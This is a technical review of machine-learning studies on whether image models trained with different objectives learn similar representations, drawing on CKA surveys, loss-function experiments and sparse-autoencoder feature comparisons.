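*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* is the broadest comparison of training objectives. It covers 64 image models, with 12 million to 1.4 billion parameters, that various developers had already trained and published. Fourteen had learned from images with captions, 20 by self-supervision and 30 by supervised classification. Ciernik and colleagues ran every model on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, flowers, satellite images and medical images. For each dataset, they took a representation from near the end of each network and calculated linear CKA for every pair of models, using at most 10,000 images.

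Sixty-four models form 2,016 pairs, so each dataset yields 2,016 similarity scores. Ciernik and colleagues correlated these scores between every two datasets and called the correlation the *consistency* of the similarities. It averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Two models that are more alike than most on one dataset are therefore usually more alike than most on another, although the scores themselves often change a good deal. The researchers also calculated consistency for particular groups of model pairs, such as all pairs of self-supervised models.

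Consistency is different from similarity. Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on flowers, and 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2 on satellite images. Two of the scores fall, but the correlation between the two lists is 1, because the second is an increasing linear function of the first. Now suppose three other pairs score 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 on flowers, and 0.89, 0.91 and 0.90 on satellite images. The models in each pair are very similar on both datasets, yet the correlation is −0.5.

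Image-text models were the most similar to each other, whatever their architecture. Self-supervised models resembled each other less on any one dataset, but their similarities, both with each other and with models trained in other ways, were the most consistent across datasets. Pairs that combined an image-text model with a supervised one had the least consistent similarities. The objective influenced consistency more than architecture or size did. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances gave the same overall pattern, except that supervised pairs became more consistent than image-text pairs.

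Only the result for image-text models directly supports the claim that a shared objective leads to similar representations. The self-supervised models had different objectives. Some learned by contrasting altered images, others by reconstructing masked patches, solving jigsaw puzzles or predicting how far an image had been rotated. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that this variety may be one reason for the group's consistency. Varied objectives would spread the CKA scores over a wide range, so small changes would have little effect on the correlation. The scores of image-text models are all high, so small changes can reorder them. The researchers also suggest that labels and captions tie features to particular categories, so the features generalise poorly to images outside those categories.

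The supervised models complicate the shared-objective view. Twenty-one of them were trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 labels, yet a cluster of mainly supervised models had high similarity on photographs of pets and low similarity on ImageNet-1k itself. Identifiability theory allows for this. A thousand labels leave many directions undetermined in a wide layer, linear CKA can be low between networks with identical predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues showed that near-optimal classifiers can arrange their classes differently. But if a shared loss and label set do not ensure high CKA, the high scores of the image-text models need further explanation.

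On ImageNet-1k, many pairs of models supported accurate classification but had dissimilar representations, as measured by CKA. On datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers or pets, the researchers found no pairs that were both accurate and dissimilar. They suggest that varied photographs contain many clues, such as the background, so models can classify them well in several ways, while telling closely related classes apart requires more specific features. Evidence that capable models converge may therefore depend on the images that researchers use to compare them.

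### Objective and data in the survey

The models' objectives are closely tied to their training data, as the number of models in each combination shows:

| Training data | Image-text | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0 | 16 | 21 |
| ImageNet-21k, with about 21,000 labels | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Hundreds of millions of images | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Billions of images | 7 | 0 | 0 |

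No image-text model was trained on either version of ImageNet, and only image-text models were trained on the largest collections. The high similarity of image-text models could therefore come from matching images with captions or from training on similar web collections, a problem Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge. Some of these collections overlap. Three of the 14 image-text models were trained on LAION-2B, and three more on a larger collection that contains it.

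The categories also simplify how the models learned. The supervised group includes four BEiT models, which learned first by predicting hidden parts of images and then from labels. If the first stage still affects their representations, the supervised group would look more varied than its objective alone would make it.

To control for architecture and size, the researchers chose six models as reference points. They took a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each type of training:

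| Type of training | ResNet-50 | Large vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP |
| Self-supervised | SimCLR | DINOv2 |
| Supervised | ResNet-50 classifier | ViT-L classifier |

They then measured how consistent each model's similarities to the three larger groups were across datasets. With linear CKA, all six models, including the image-text and supervised ones, had the most consistent similarities to the self-supervised group. The pattern was much the same for both architectures, which is good evidence that architecture did not produce it. But the six models learned from different images, and SimCLR and DINOv2 differ in objective as well as data. The control also measures only how consistent similarities are across datasets, so it does not show that two models with the same objective are more similar when their data are the same.

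Another control changed the data and kept the architectures fixed. Ciernik and colleagues compared two versions of each of four convolutional networks, one trained to classify objects in ImageNet-1k and the other to classify scenes in Places365. Similarities among the scene classifiers were more consistent than those among the object classifiers. The researchers suggest that a narrower domain leaves fewer possible solutions. However, the labels differed as well as the images, so this control also changed the task. Each group of four networks also has only six pairs, and a correlation over six points is unstable.

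The chance agreement that Gröger and colleagues found in small samples is a much smaller concern here than the confounding of objective with data, which no similarity measure can remove. With 10,000 images, two unrelated representations that each spread their variance evenly over 100 directions would score only about 0.01.

### Nine loss functions with the same labels

Researchers can avoid most of these confounds by training new networks. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on the same ImageNet images and labels with nine different objectives. These included ordinary cross-entropy, squared error, and a loss that treats every label as a separate yes-or-no question. Others added a penalty or constraint to cross-entropy.

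To compare representations, the researchers used two networks per objective, each with a different random start. Pairs with the same objective therefore provided a baseline for pairs with different ones. Corresponding layers had highly similar representations through most of the network, whatever the objective. Consistent differences appeared only from about the 13th of the network's 16 blocks onward. In those blocks, two networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy were substantially more similar to each other than to networks trained with another loss.

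Label smoothing, one of the nine objectives, illustrates why the last layers are so sensitive. Ordinary classification sets the target probability to 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label. Label smoothing mixes these targets with equal probabilities for all labels. If the equal probabilities have a weight of 0.1 and there are 1,000 labels, the target becomes 0.9001 for the correct label and 0.0001 for each of the others. The optimal log ratio between the correct label's probability and any other's is then log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, for every image of the class. By the algebra of Roeder and colleagues, a network that matched these targets exactly would have to represent all photographs of spaniels identically in every direction that the labels determine.

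Real networks do not match the targets exactly, but the measurements point the same way. Every objective that improved on the accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy also separated the classes more in the layer before the output, and the images within each class varied less. This reduced what other classifiers could do with the representation. Kornblith and colleagues tested it on several new tasks, including the recognition of car models:

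| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Cars, with the network left unchanged | Cars, after retraining the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Cosine softmax scores each label by the angle between the label's vector and the representation. In the middle column, a linear classifier used the representation just before the output without changing it. The large differences there show that changing the loss can alter which properties are easy to read from that layer, even when accuracy on the original task barely changes. Retraining the whole network removed nearly all the differences. This fits the finding that earlier layers were alike, although retraining could also have restored features that the network had lost.

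The experiment isolates the effect of the loss formula better than any survey of existing models. It provides less evidence about the effect of the task, because all nine objectives used the same labels. In *I-Con*'s terms, the target distribution p was the same for most of them and only slightly different for label smoothing. The similarity of the earlier layers could therefore come from the shared labels, images or architecture.

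### Classification and contrastive learning

In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021), Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues changed the targets as well. They trained three ResNet-50 networks to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10 and three more on the same photographs with SimCLR, a contrastive method that compares altered copies of images without using labels.

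Each block in a ResNet calculates an update r(x) and adds it to its input x. Grigg and colleagues compared the updates and the sums, x + r(x), separately. The updates were similar in the first few layers, perhaps because both kinds of network detect simple edges there, but much less similar in later layers. The sums remained similar through most of the network. The researchers conclude that "similar structure is recovered by solving different problems".

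Part of this contrast may come from the network's design, because each sum includes everything earlier blocks have added. High-variance directions dominate linear CKA, so the sums can score close to 1 even if the latest updates have nothing in common.

The sums also diverged quickly in the last group of blocks. To find out why, the researchers made two altered versions of every test image and compared a network's representations of them. In SimCLR networks, the two representations became more alike with depth, especially near the end. In the classifiers, they became less alike until the last group of blocks, where similarity rose slightly. The researchers also compared each layer with the class labels. This similarity rose with depth in both kinds of network, but much faster at the end of the classifiers.

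SimCLR networks learned to separate the classes without seeing labels, but classifiers did not learn to ignore SimCLR's alterations to the images. Networks with different objectives may become similar because one objective indirectly rewards what the other rewards directly. Altered copies of a ship photograph still show a ship, so representing them similarly can help to group ships together. On this account, the networks' middle layers are similar partly because their objectives overlap, which is compatible with the shared-objective view. General convergence would explain the same similarity without overlapping objectives.

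This comparison is less controlled than the one between nine losses. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes through the data, while the classifiers trained for 300 and saw milder alterations of the images. The alterations are part of the objective in contrastive learning but act as extra data in classification, so an experimenter can't easily hold them constant without making one of the methods unusual.

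*Model stitching* gives a different answer about the same two objectives. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, and tests whether the combination still works. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports that SimCLR networks and classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 performed well when joined in either direction, although their CKA scores were lower than those between two networks that differed only in random initialization. The paper concludes that the representations differ only in directions that do not matter for classification.

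That conclusion depends on using classification as the test. A stitched network needs only the information that identifies the class, and the connecting layer can discard everything else. If one network represents the angle at which a ship was photographed and the other doesn't, they can still pass a stitching test that requires only the label "ship". CKA can detect this difference if the angle accounts for enough variance. The difference matters when comparing dictionaries, because a sparse feature for the angle would exist in only one of the two networks.

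The survey of 64 models may overstate how much objectives affect middle layers, because Ciernik and colleagues took representations from near the end of each network, where the layer-by-layer results show that objectives make the most difference. The layer they used for self-supervised models may also be further from the training task than the layers they used for the others. For example, SimCLR trains the main network with a small additional network, called a head, on top, and the loss compares the vectors that the head produces. Grigg and colleagues suggest that this head acts as a buffer, which lets the main network keep information about the classes instead of fitting the contrastive loss immediately. The last layer of SimCLR's main network may therefore correspond to an earlier stage of processing than the last hidden layer of a classifier.

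### Changing the labels on the same images

The experiments described so far compare objectives that are either the same or different. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, instead varied how much two networks' tasks overlapped and, separately, how much their data overlapped. The networks in each comparison had the same architecture.

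In *dataset splitting*, two networks learn the same task from different samples of a dataset, and the researchers choose what fraction of the examples both receive. In *task splitting*, they choose how much the networks' labels overlap. With an ordinary dataset, it is hard to change the labels without also changing the images. If one network learns to recognise cats and dogs and another learns to recognise dogs and trucks, they also train on different photographs, because each photograph belongs to one class.

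Li and colleagues built a dataset called ColorShapeDigit800K, whose images vary in colour, shape and digit, so that they could change the training labels without changing the images. When the two networks' tasks overlap least, one network predicts an attribute with eight possible values and the other predicts a different attribute with ten. When the tasks overlap most, both networks predict the combination of all three attributes, which has 8 × 10 × 10 = 800 possible values. Any change in the similarity of the networks' representations must then come from the labels, apart from random variation between runs.

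An idealised case shows what the shared-objective view predicts. Suppose each network represents the attributes it must predict and discards the rest. Suppose also that the attributes vary independently, have equally many values and receive equal variance. If one network predicts a attributes, the other predicts b, and s of these are the same, then

CKA = s / √(ab)

Two networks that each predict one attribute score 0 if the attributes differ and 1 if they are the same. If each network predicts two attributes and one of those is shared, the score is 0.5. The score is about 0.58 when one network predicts all three attributes and the other predicts only one. Real networks keep some information that their objective does not require, so their scores should vary less than these.

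The number of classes rises along with the overlap, so the design does not separate their effects. A classifier with eight labels has at most seven independent log ratios to match, while one with 800 labels has up to 799. Networks with 800 labels might be more similar because each has less freedom, rather than because they share a task. The multitask scaling hypothesis of Huh and colleagues would also predict this. Comparing two networks that both predict the same eight-valued attribute would help separate these explanations, since they would have complete overlap but few classes. If they were about as similar as two networks with 800 labels, the shared task would be the better explanation.

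Li and colleagues summarised the strength of each effect with *mutual information*, the average PMI of two variables. Here it measures how much one can learn about the similarity of the networks from their degree of overlap, with zero meaning nothing. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 for both together.

These figures suggest that task overlap was the better predictor in these experiments, but they do not measure its importance in general. Mutual information depends on the range of values tested, so varying data overlap from 90 to 100 per cent would reveal less about its effect than varying it from 0 to 100. The figures are also not parts of one total. If the two kinds of overlap had varied independently in a single experiment, their joint mutual information would have been at least 0.360 + 0.566 = 0.926, apart from estimation error. The joint figure was only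 0.747, which implies either that the overlaps did not vary independently or that the figures come from separate experiments.

"Task" also has a narrower meaning here than "objective" has in the survey by Ciernik and colleagues, because the networks predicted different labels through the same kind of training. The results therefore show that targets matter when the loss formula stays the same, but not how similar a classifier would be to a network that learned from the same images by masked reconstruction. The nine-loss experiment by Kornblith and colleagues instead changed the formula and kept the labels. Together, the two experiments suggest that networks can have similar middle layers without sharing a loss formula, and that sharing one does not guarantee similar representations.

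### Language models and the amount of data

The mutual information figures come from the first version of the study, released in May 2025. Vu, Li and colleagues presented a revised version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It covers models from small classifiers to large language models, as well as diffusion models, which generate images. The revised version is worded more cautiously, calling data overlap and task overlap "factors" where the first version called them "possible causal factors". It reports that both are positively associated with similarity in many of the settings tested. The evidence is clear for image and text classification, and weaker for language generation.

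The weaker trend matters because most large language models learn by generating text, but it does not necessarily mean that their objective has little effect. Two models that predict the next token in different documents still share much of their task, including grammar and the use of common words. They could already be very similar before the researchers add any overlap, so adding it would make little difference. If the models were dissimilar at every level of overlap, the weak trend would be stronger evidence against both factors.

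The amount of data may matter as well. Suppose two networks estimate some property of each word by averaging n noisy examples, and a fraction o of the examples is the same for both. Let S be the variance of the true property across words, and N the variance of the noise in one example. The correlation between the networks' estimates is then

(S + oN/n) / (S + N/n)

With S = 1, N = 100 and n = 100 examples per word, the correlation rises from 0.5 with no overlap to 1 with complete overlap. With 10,000 examples per word, it rises only from 0.99 to 1. Sharing examples therefore has a large effect when data are scarce that nearly disappears when data are plentiful, provided that both samples come from the same source.

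In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained groups of networks on regression and classification tasks, adding independent noise to each network's training set. Both the signal-to-noise ratio and the number of examples influenced how similar the networks' representations became. Similar patterns appeared in networks trained on real data and in a very simple model. An experiment on objectives therefore needs to keep the amount and quality of data constant too. If one task has fewer examples per label or less reliable labels than another, two networks could differ because the one with worse data learned its task less accurately, not because the tasks reward different features.

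### Similarity and shared weaknesses

Vu and colleagues also tested whether similar image models share weaknesses. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Some also fool models that the attacker never used, so an attacker can target a model without access to its weights. In the revised study, adversarial examples transferred more easily between image models with more similar representations.

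This gives the similarity scores some practical meaning. Adversarial alterations are small and can exploit directions that account for little of a representation's variance. Linear CKA gives such directions little weight, so networks with high similarity scores would not necessarily be vulnerable to the same attacks. But the result is an association and does not show that similarity makes attacks transfer. Training on the same images or labels could make two networks similar and, separately, teach them to rely on the same fragile patterns. To show causation, researchers would have to change the similarity of two networks while keeping their data and tasks the same, for example by adding a loss term that pushes their representations apart.

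## Sparse features shared by vision models with different objectives

Similarity scores for whole layers suggest that image networks trained with different objectives are fairly similar up to their middle layers and diverge near the output. Dictionaries of sparse features can show which image properties account for this difference, because these networks can all process the same photographs.

### One dictionary for three image models

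Thasarathan and colleagues trained a *universal sparse autoencoder* on the final layers of three vision transformers. DINOv2 had learned by self-distillation and masked prediction, SigLIP by matching images with captions, and the third, called simply ViT, by classifying ImageNet photographs. Each network has its own encoder and its own dictionary of 6,144 features, but the dictionaries share one numbering, so feature 500 has to work as the same feature in all three. Each training step has four parts:

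1. The three networks process the same batch of ImageNet photographs. This gives a table of activations A⁽ʲ⁾ for each network j, with one row per image patch.
2. The program picks one network i at random. That network's encoder turns its activations into a sparse code Z, keeping only the K strongest features for each patch.
3. Every network's dictionary D⁽ʲ⁾ decodes this same code into a reconstruction ZD⁽ʲ⁾ of that network's own activations.
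4. The SAE loss adds up the three reconstruction errors, ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − ZD⁽ʲ⁾‖, and the program updates the encoder and dictionary of network i.

After training, each encoder works on its own, whereas a crosscoder sums its encoders' outputs. A researcher can therefore give all three networks the same image patch and compare which features each one activates.

The shared code is somewhat less accurate than separate codes. On ImageNet, the universal SAE explained 77 per cent of the variance in DINOv2's activations, 61 per cent in SigLIP's and 59 per cent in ViT's, while separate SAEs explained about 80, 70 and 70 per cent. A code from one network also reconstructed the other two networks' activations better than guessing their average would, so the networks have at least some features in common.

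### Firing entropy and co-firing

A feature *fires* in a network when its strength on a patch exceeds a threshold. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of a feature's firings that occur in each of the three networks. Its *firing entropy* is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

A feature that fires equally often in all three networks has an entropy of 1, and one that fires in a single network has an entropy of 0. If it fires equally often in only two networks, the entropy is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. Thasarathan and colleagues found more than 1,000 features at the maximum and a second peak near 0.6, about where features shared by two networks would be. Few features had an entropy below 0.2.

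Firing entropy ignores which patches a feature fires on. A feature that fired on 1,000 patches of dogs in one network, 1,000 patches of trucks in another and 1,000 patches of sky in the third would still have an entropy of 1. The second measure, the *co-fire proportion*, avoids this problem. For network i it is

(patches on which the feature fires in all three networks) / (patches on which it fires in network i)

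The proportion was 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for ViT. For roughly the 100 most important features, it was between 0.5 and 0.8. If a feature fired independently on 1 per cent of patches in each network, the proportion would be 0.0001, so the agreement is far above chance. However, when a feature fires in one network, it usually does not fire in at least one of the others.

Thasarathan and colleagues take DINOv2's lower proportion as a sign that SigLIP and ViT share more features with each other. The measure gives little support for this, because a co-fire requires a feature to fire in all three networks. Each feature therefore has the same number of co-fires in every network, and a lower proportion in DINOv2 means that the feature fires on more patches there. Counting co-fires separately for each pair of networks would test the suggestion directly.

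The researchers also report that the most widely shared features are the most important. They define a feature's importance as its *energy*, the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction. Energy correlated with the number of co-fires at 0.63 across all features and at 0.89 across features with more than 1,000 co-fires. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. Suppose two features have dictionary vectors of equal length and activate equally strongly when they fire, but one fires on ten times as many patches. Its average activation is then ten times as high, so its energy is a hundred times as high. If both features have the same co-fire proportion, it also has ten times as many co-fires. A fairer test would compare energy with the co-fire proportion among features that fire equally often.

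### Joint and separate dictionaries

A universal SAE might create shared features that the networks would not show on their own. To check this, Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each network and matched its decoder vectors one to one with the network's vectors in the universal SAE. The matched vectors had a cosine above 0.5 for 23 per cent of features in SigLIP, 26 per cent in DINOv2 and 38 per cent in ViT. Random vectors with the same mean and variance produced no such matches. The 1,000 features that co-fired most frequently had closer counterparts, with an average cosine of 0.65 in DINOv2, 0.52 in ViT and 0.40 in SigLIP.

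The researchers conclude that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. But they compared the matches only with random vectors, not with a seed baseline, so SAE instability could also explain many of the unmatched features.

Joint training also favours shared features, as a crosscoder's loss does. Three networks give nine combinations of encoder and dictionary, and a shared feature can lower the error in all nine. A feature that exists only in DINOv2 can lower it in just one, where DINOv2 supplies the code and is also the network being reconstructed. Low-entropy features are therefore scarce partly because of the method. Methods such as SPARC and the Coupled SAE reward agreement between networks even more directly, so their counts of shared features have the same limitation.

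*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead gives its dictionary both shared and private entries. Some shared entries respond to part of an image, such as clouds, children or a distinctive texture, and others respond to the layout of the whole image. The private entries depend strongly on the model. This agrees with the finding that networks share simple and fairly abstract features but also have some of their own.

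### Features found in only one model

Thasarathan and colleagues searched the low-entropy features for ones specific to DINOv2 or SigLIP. The features found only in DINOv2 mostly respond to spatial properties. Some fire on lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and some on scenes viewed at an angle from the left or right. Others fire on surfaces that slope uphill, groups of objects at different depths, the corners and top faces of boxes, and the brims of domes.

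The SigLIP features often combine an object with printed symbols. One fires on star shapes and on the word "star", or just some of its letters, printed on signs and bottle caps. Another fires on musical instruments and written notes, and a third on the letter C.

The researchers attribute both groups to the training objectives. They think that training on different crops and hidden patches makes DINOv2 sensitive to perspective and geometry, and that training on captions leads SigLIP to link pictures with printed words, because the caption "star" suits both a picture of a star and a sign with the word on it.

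The explanation for DINOv2's tilt features is plausible, because two crops of a photograph usually have the same tilt and a network could use it to match them. But if DINOv2 had lacked these features, one could have argued that self-distillation taught it to ignore the point of view, so it is easy to explain either result. A convincing test would require predicting in advance which features an objective will add or remove.

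The training data could also explain this result, because they varied along with the objective, as they did in the survey of 64 image models. ViT learned from ImageNet, while DINOv2 and SigLIP learned from different and much larger collections. Web images contain many signs, labels and book covers, and their captions often repeat the printed words. A self-distilled network trained on SigLIP's images might also have developed features for text. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) makes this more likely, because it finds relationships between words in self-supervised image models with no language training. Matching captions may still strengthen such features.

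The training objective also affects where in an image a feature fires. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) connected three image models to a language model through a linear map, trained so that an existing SAE for the language model could also reconstruct the image patches. The SAE's features already had written labels, such as "cat". For each photograph, the researchers took the three most active features at each layer and kept those whose label named an object in the picture. They then checked whether the patch that activated each feature most lay inside a box drawn around the object.

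With the language model Gemma-2-2B, the patch was in the right place 92.7 per cent of the time for DINOv2, 70.2 per cent for I-JEPA and 20.1 per cent for CLIP. Kravets and colleagues argue that CLIP's loss compares a single summary of the image with the caption, so it does not reward keeping information about a cat in the patches that show the cat. DINOv2's objective also covers individual patches. I-JEPA learns by predicting the representations of hidden regions from visible ones, which spreads some information from each patch to its neighbours.

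CLIP's result may be close to chance. If the boxes covered a fifth of the image on average, a randomly chosen patch would fall inside a box 20 per cent of the time. The score also depends on the language model. CLIP did noticeably better with the larger Gemma-2-9B, although DINOv2 remained well ahead with every language model tested. The three image models also learned from different data. The features belong to the language model's dictionary, so the experiment does not compare the image models' own dictionaries.

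Co-firing may understate how similar the features of SigLIP and DINOv2 are. If SigLIP ties information to its location in the image as loosely as CLIP does, its "cat" feature may fire on a patch of carpet while DINOv2's fires on the cat. The two networks would have the same feature for the image as a whole, but the mismatch would lower the co-fire proportion, which compares patches.

### Four transformers of the same design

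*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024) compared four vision transformers with the same architecture, patch size and image size. Each was trained with a different objective: classification, contrastive image-text learning (CLIP), self-distillation (DINO) or masked reconstruction (MAE). All except CLIP were trained on ImageNet-1k, so differences between those three cannot come from the choice of training images.

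The researchers defined a concept as a region of activation space that may be curved, rather than using SAEs. This avoids the assumption that every feature is a direction. To find such regions, they collected patch representations from a quarter of the ImageNet training images and compressed them with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then used a clustering method, HDBSCAN, to find dense groups and give each patch a degree of membership in every group.

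To compare two networks, they took every pair of patches and measured how similar the two patches' memberships were in each network. If these similarities are sᵢⱼ in the first network and tᵢⱼ in the second, then

concept alignment = 1 − average of |sᵢⱼ − tᵢⱼ|

When each patch belongs wholly to one group, this is the Rand index, the fraction of pairs that both networks put together or both keep apart. Unrelated groupings can score very high. With ten equal-sized groups in each network, two random groupings agree on 82 per cent of pairs, and with a hundred they agree on 98 per cent, because most pairs are apart in both. Partial membership changes these figures, but a high score alone is still weak evidence that the networks group patches similarly.

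Every pair of networks was more alike in the first half of their layers than in the second. The number of groups generally grew with depth, which would tend to raise chance agreement in later layers, so chance agreement is unlikely to explain the decline. However, the clustering became less reliable with depth. When the researchers repeated it on the same network, the two runs had an alignment of only about 0.84 in the late layers of most models, so some of the divergence between networks may come from the method.

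DINO and MAE were more similar to each other than to CLIP or the classifier. All three ImageNet models had the same design and were trained on the same photographs, which suggests that the classifier differed because of its labels or other details of its training, such as how the developers altered the images. The result fits the shared-objective view only loosely, because DINO's self-distillation and MAE's masked reconstruction are different objectives, although neither rewards a network for sorting images into a fixed set of classes.

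Vielhaben and colleagues also matched individual concepts between DINO and MAE at the sixth of their twelve layers. The concepts for blurriness and zebra stripes each had a close match in the other model. Some concepts, including a vertical texture and a pattern resembling fountains and fog, had no close match. Most concepts at this layer, shared or not, concerned texture and structure more than objects.

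The classifier changed most abruptly near the end, between layers 9 and 10, where its groups became much more like the ImageNet classes. The other three networks changed most between layers 6 and 7. At layer 11, maps of the concepts placed different kinds of dog close together in CLIP, DINO and MAE, and DINO and MAE also grouped human body parts such as necks, shoulders and legs. The classifier's map was much less ordered in this way. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that more supervision is associated with less semantic structure, and suggest that a classifier may benefit from pushing similar classes apart to avoid confusing them.

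This fits Nielsen and colleagues' result that a nearly perfect classifier can arrange its classes in many ways, so it need not place spaniels and terriers closer to wolves than to trucks. Captions describe an image more loosely than class labels do, and many could suit several similar images, so CLIP's training favors preserving such relationships more than classifier training does.

The evidence for a general trend is thin, however, because it rests on a visual comparison of maps, and the main contrast is between one classifier and three other networks. The classifier's late layers were also the hardest to map. From layer 8 onwards, compression distorted the original distances much more than in the other networks, and repeated clusterings agreed poorly. Some of the missing structure may therefore have been lost in the compression. Measuring the distances between dog breeds in the original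 activations would help show whether it was.

### Rosetta Neurons

An older approach looks for individual neurons with counterparts in other networks. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight types of image model, including classifiers, DINO, MAE, CLIP and several generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images. A GAN generated 1,600 images, and the other networks processed them. The researchers then correlated the activity of every neuron in the GAN with every neuron in another network, across all images and positions, and kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches.

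A unit of the GAN counted as a Rosetta Neuron if it had such a partner in every other network in the comparison. After the researchers merged units with similar activity, about 50 concepts typically remained for each dataset. For photographs of tench, a fish often pictured in an angler's hands, these concepts included the fish, the angler's head, hands and shirt, and contours, shading and skin tone. The paper concludes that such concepts are part of the natural world and that models can learn them whatever their task or architecture.

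This anticipated the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and the same objection applies. Most of the networks had learned from ImageNet, so the shared concepts could reflect that dataset as much as the world. CLIP had learned from other images, so ImageNet alone can't fully explain the overlap, but web images contain many of the same things. Fifty concepts are also very few compared with the thousands of units in each network. The experiment shows that networks trained on different objectives share some features, but it doesn't measure how common those features are.

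In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. For vision, they paired diffusion models with OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, a model family trained by masked autoencoding. The networks had between 80 million and 5 billion parameters. The researchers used 50,000 generated images and a stricter rule that counted two neurons as shared only if each was the other's best match.

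The number of matches followed a power law:

matches = c·N^α

where N is the number of neurons in each network and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has four times as many matches, so the matched share falls to 40 per cent of its former level. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend. Pairing activations from mismatched positions left only about 20 to 100 matches. Neither chance nor architecture alone can therefore account for the growth.

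The matched neurons also became more selective. GPT-5.4 examined the 20 images that activated each neuron most and judged whether one visual property explained them all. In larger networks, one property explained the images for more of the matched neurons but fewer of the others. Dravid and colleagues explain both trends by competition between features for neurons. They assume that the importance of the r-th most important feature falls as r^(−β), and that the most important features have their own neurons while the rest are in superposition. The number of features with their own neuron then grows as N^(1/β), so an α between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a β between about 2 and 1.4.

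The crucial assumption for the dispute about objectives is that matched networks rank features by importance in the same order. Dravid and colleagues justify it by supposing that the networks learn from similar data, but a feature's importance also depends on the task. If a diffusion model needed fine textures that CLIP could ignore, the two would rank textures differently, and the theory would not predict how many neurons they share. The falling share of matches does not refute general convergence, since two networks may share many more features but pack them into neurons differently.

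In vision, the growth curves always pair a generative model with one that has another objective. No curve compares two DINOv2 networks that differ only in their random start, so it is impossible to tell how many matches the change of objective removes. The training data also differ. One exception, DINOv3, is a hint that the objective matters. Its matches did not clearly grow with size, and its training adds a constraint that keeps relationships between patches close to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how neurons organise features, but they did not test it separately, and DINOv3 also learned from more images than DINOv2.

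### Comparisons with the same training images

A network can have a feature that another lacks even when both were trained on the same data with the same objective. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) broke down each network's activations for one class of image into ten concepts. They then predicted the strength of each concept from the other network's activations, using a linear model with a penalty that favours few inputs. The correlation between predicted and actual strength measures how well the other network represents the concept.

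Most concepts had correlations above 0.6, but some important ones did not. For example, the researchers could not use a small vision transformer to accurately predict a ResNet-50's concept for hands lifting a barbell. The predictions were too high for pictures of weights alone and too low for people near gym equipment. Both networks had learned to classify ImageNet, so this difference cannot come from the objective or the photographs. Features that seem unique to DINOv2 or SigLIP may likewise come from something other than the models' objectives.

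Kondapaneni and colleagues also compared DINO with MAE, after training both further to identify bird species. Of their four pairs, this was the only one in which neither network had several important concepts that the other represented poorly. The shared final task may have made the networks' features more similar, or their original objectives may have already produced similar features. Comparing the networks before the extra training would distinguish these explanations.

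The studies differ in how well they isolate the objective:

| Comparison | Same training images? | Same architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT (Thasarathan and colleagues) | No | Similar |
| CLIP, I-JEPA and DINOv2 (Kravets and colleagues) | No | Similar |
| Classifier, DINO and MAE (Vielhaben and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| CLIP and any of those three (Vielhaben and colleagues) | No | Yes |
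| ImageNet models only (*Rosetta Neurons*) | Yes | Some pairs |
| Diffusion models and others (Dravid and colleagues) | No | Similar |
| DINO and MAE, both retrained on birds (Kondapaneni and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |

Even the comparisons that use the same images lack a baseline from pairs of networks that share an objective and differ only in their random initialization.

A small experiment by Kondapaneni and colleagues comes closer to showing how an objective affects which features a network learns. They added a pink square at a random place in some photographs of birds, then trained two ResNet-18 networks to identify the species. For the first network, the square appeared on 70 per cent of the pictures of one species, the common eider. For the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it gave no information about the label. Both networks were about 34 per cent accurate.

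The first network developed a concept for the pink square because the square helped to predict the label. The second network's activations predicted two of the first network's other concepts well, but their predictions of this concept's strength had a correlation near zero with its actual strength. The second network was trained on far more pink squares, so exposure to a property was not enough to produce a usable feature.

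This experiment changes how the labels relate to the images but keeps the loss the same, and it covers only one artificial feature in one pair of networks. A direct test of the objective could train a network to reconstruct masked parts of the second set of photographs. Completing a half-hidden square requires recognising it, so if the shared-objective view is right, this network should develop the feature that the classifier lacked.

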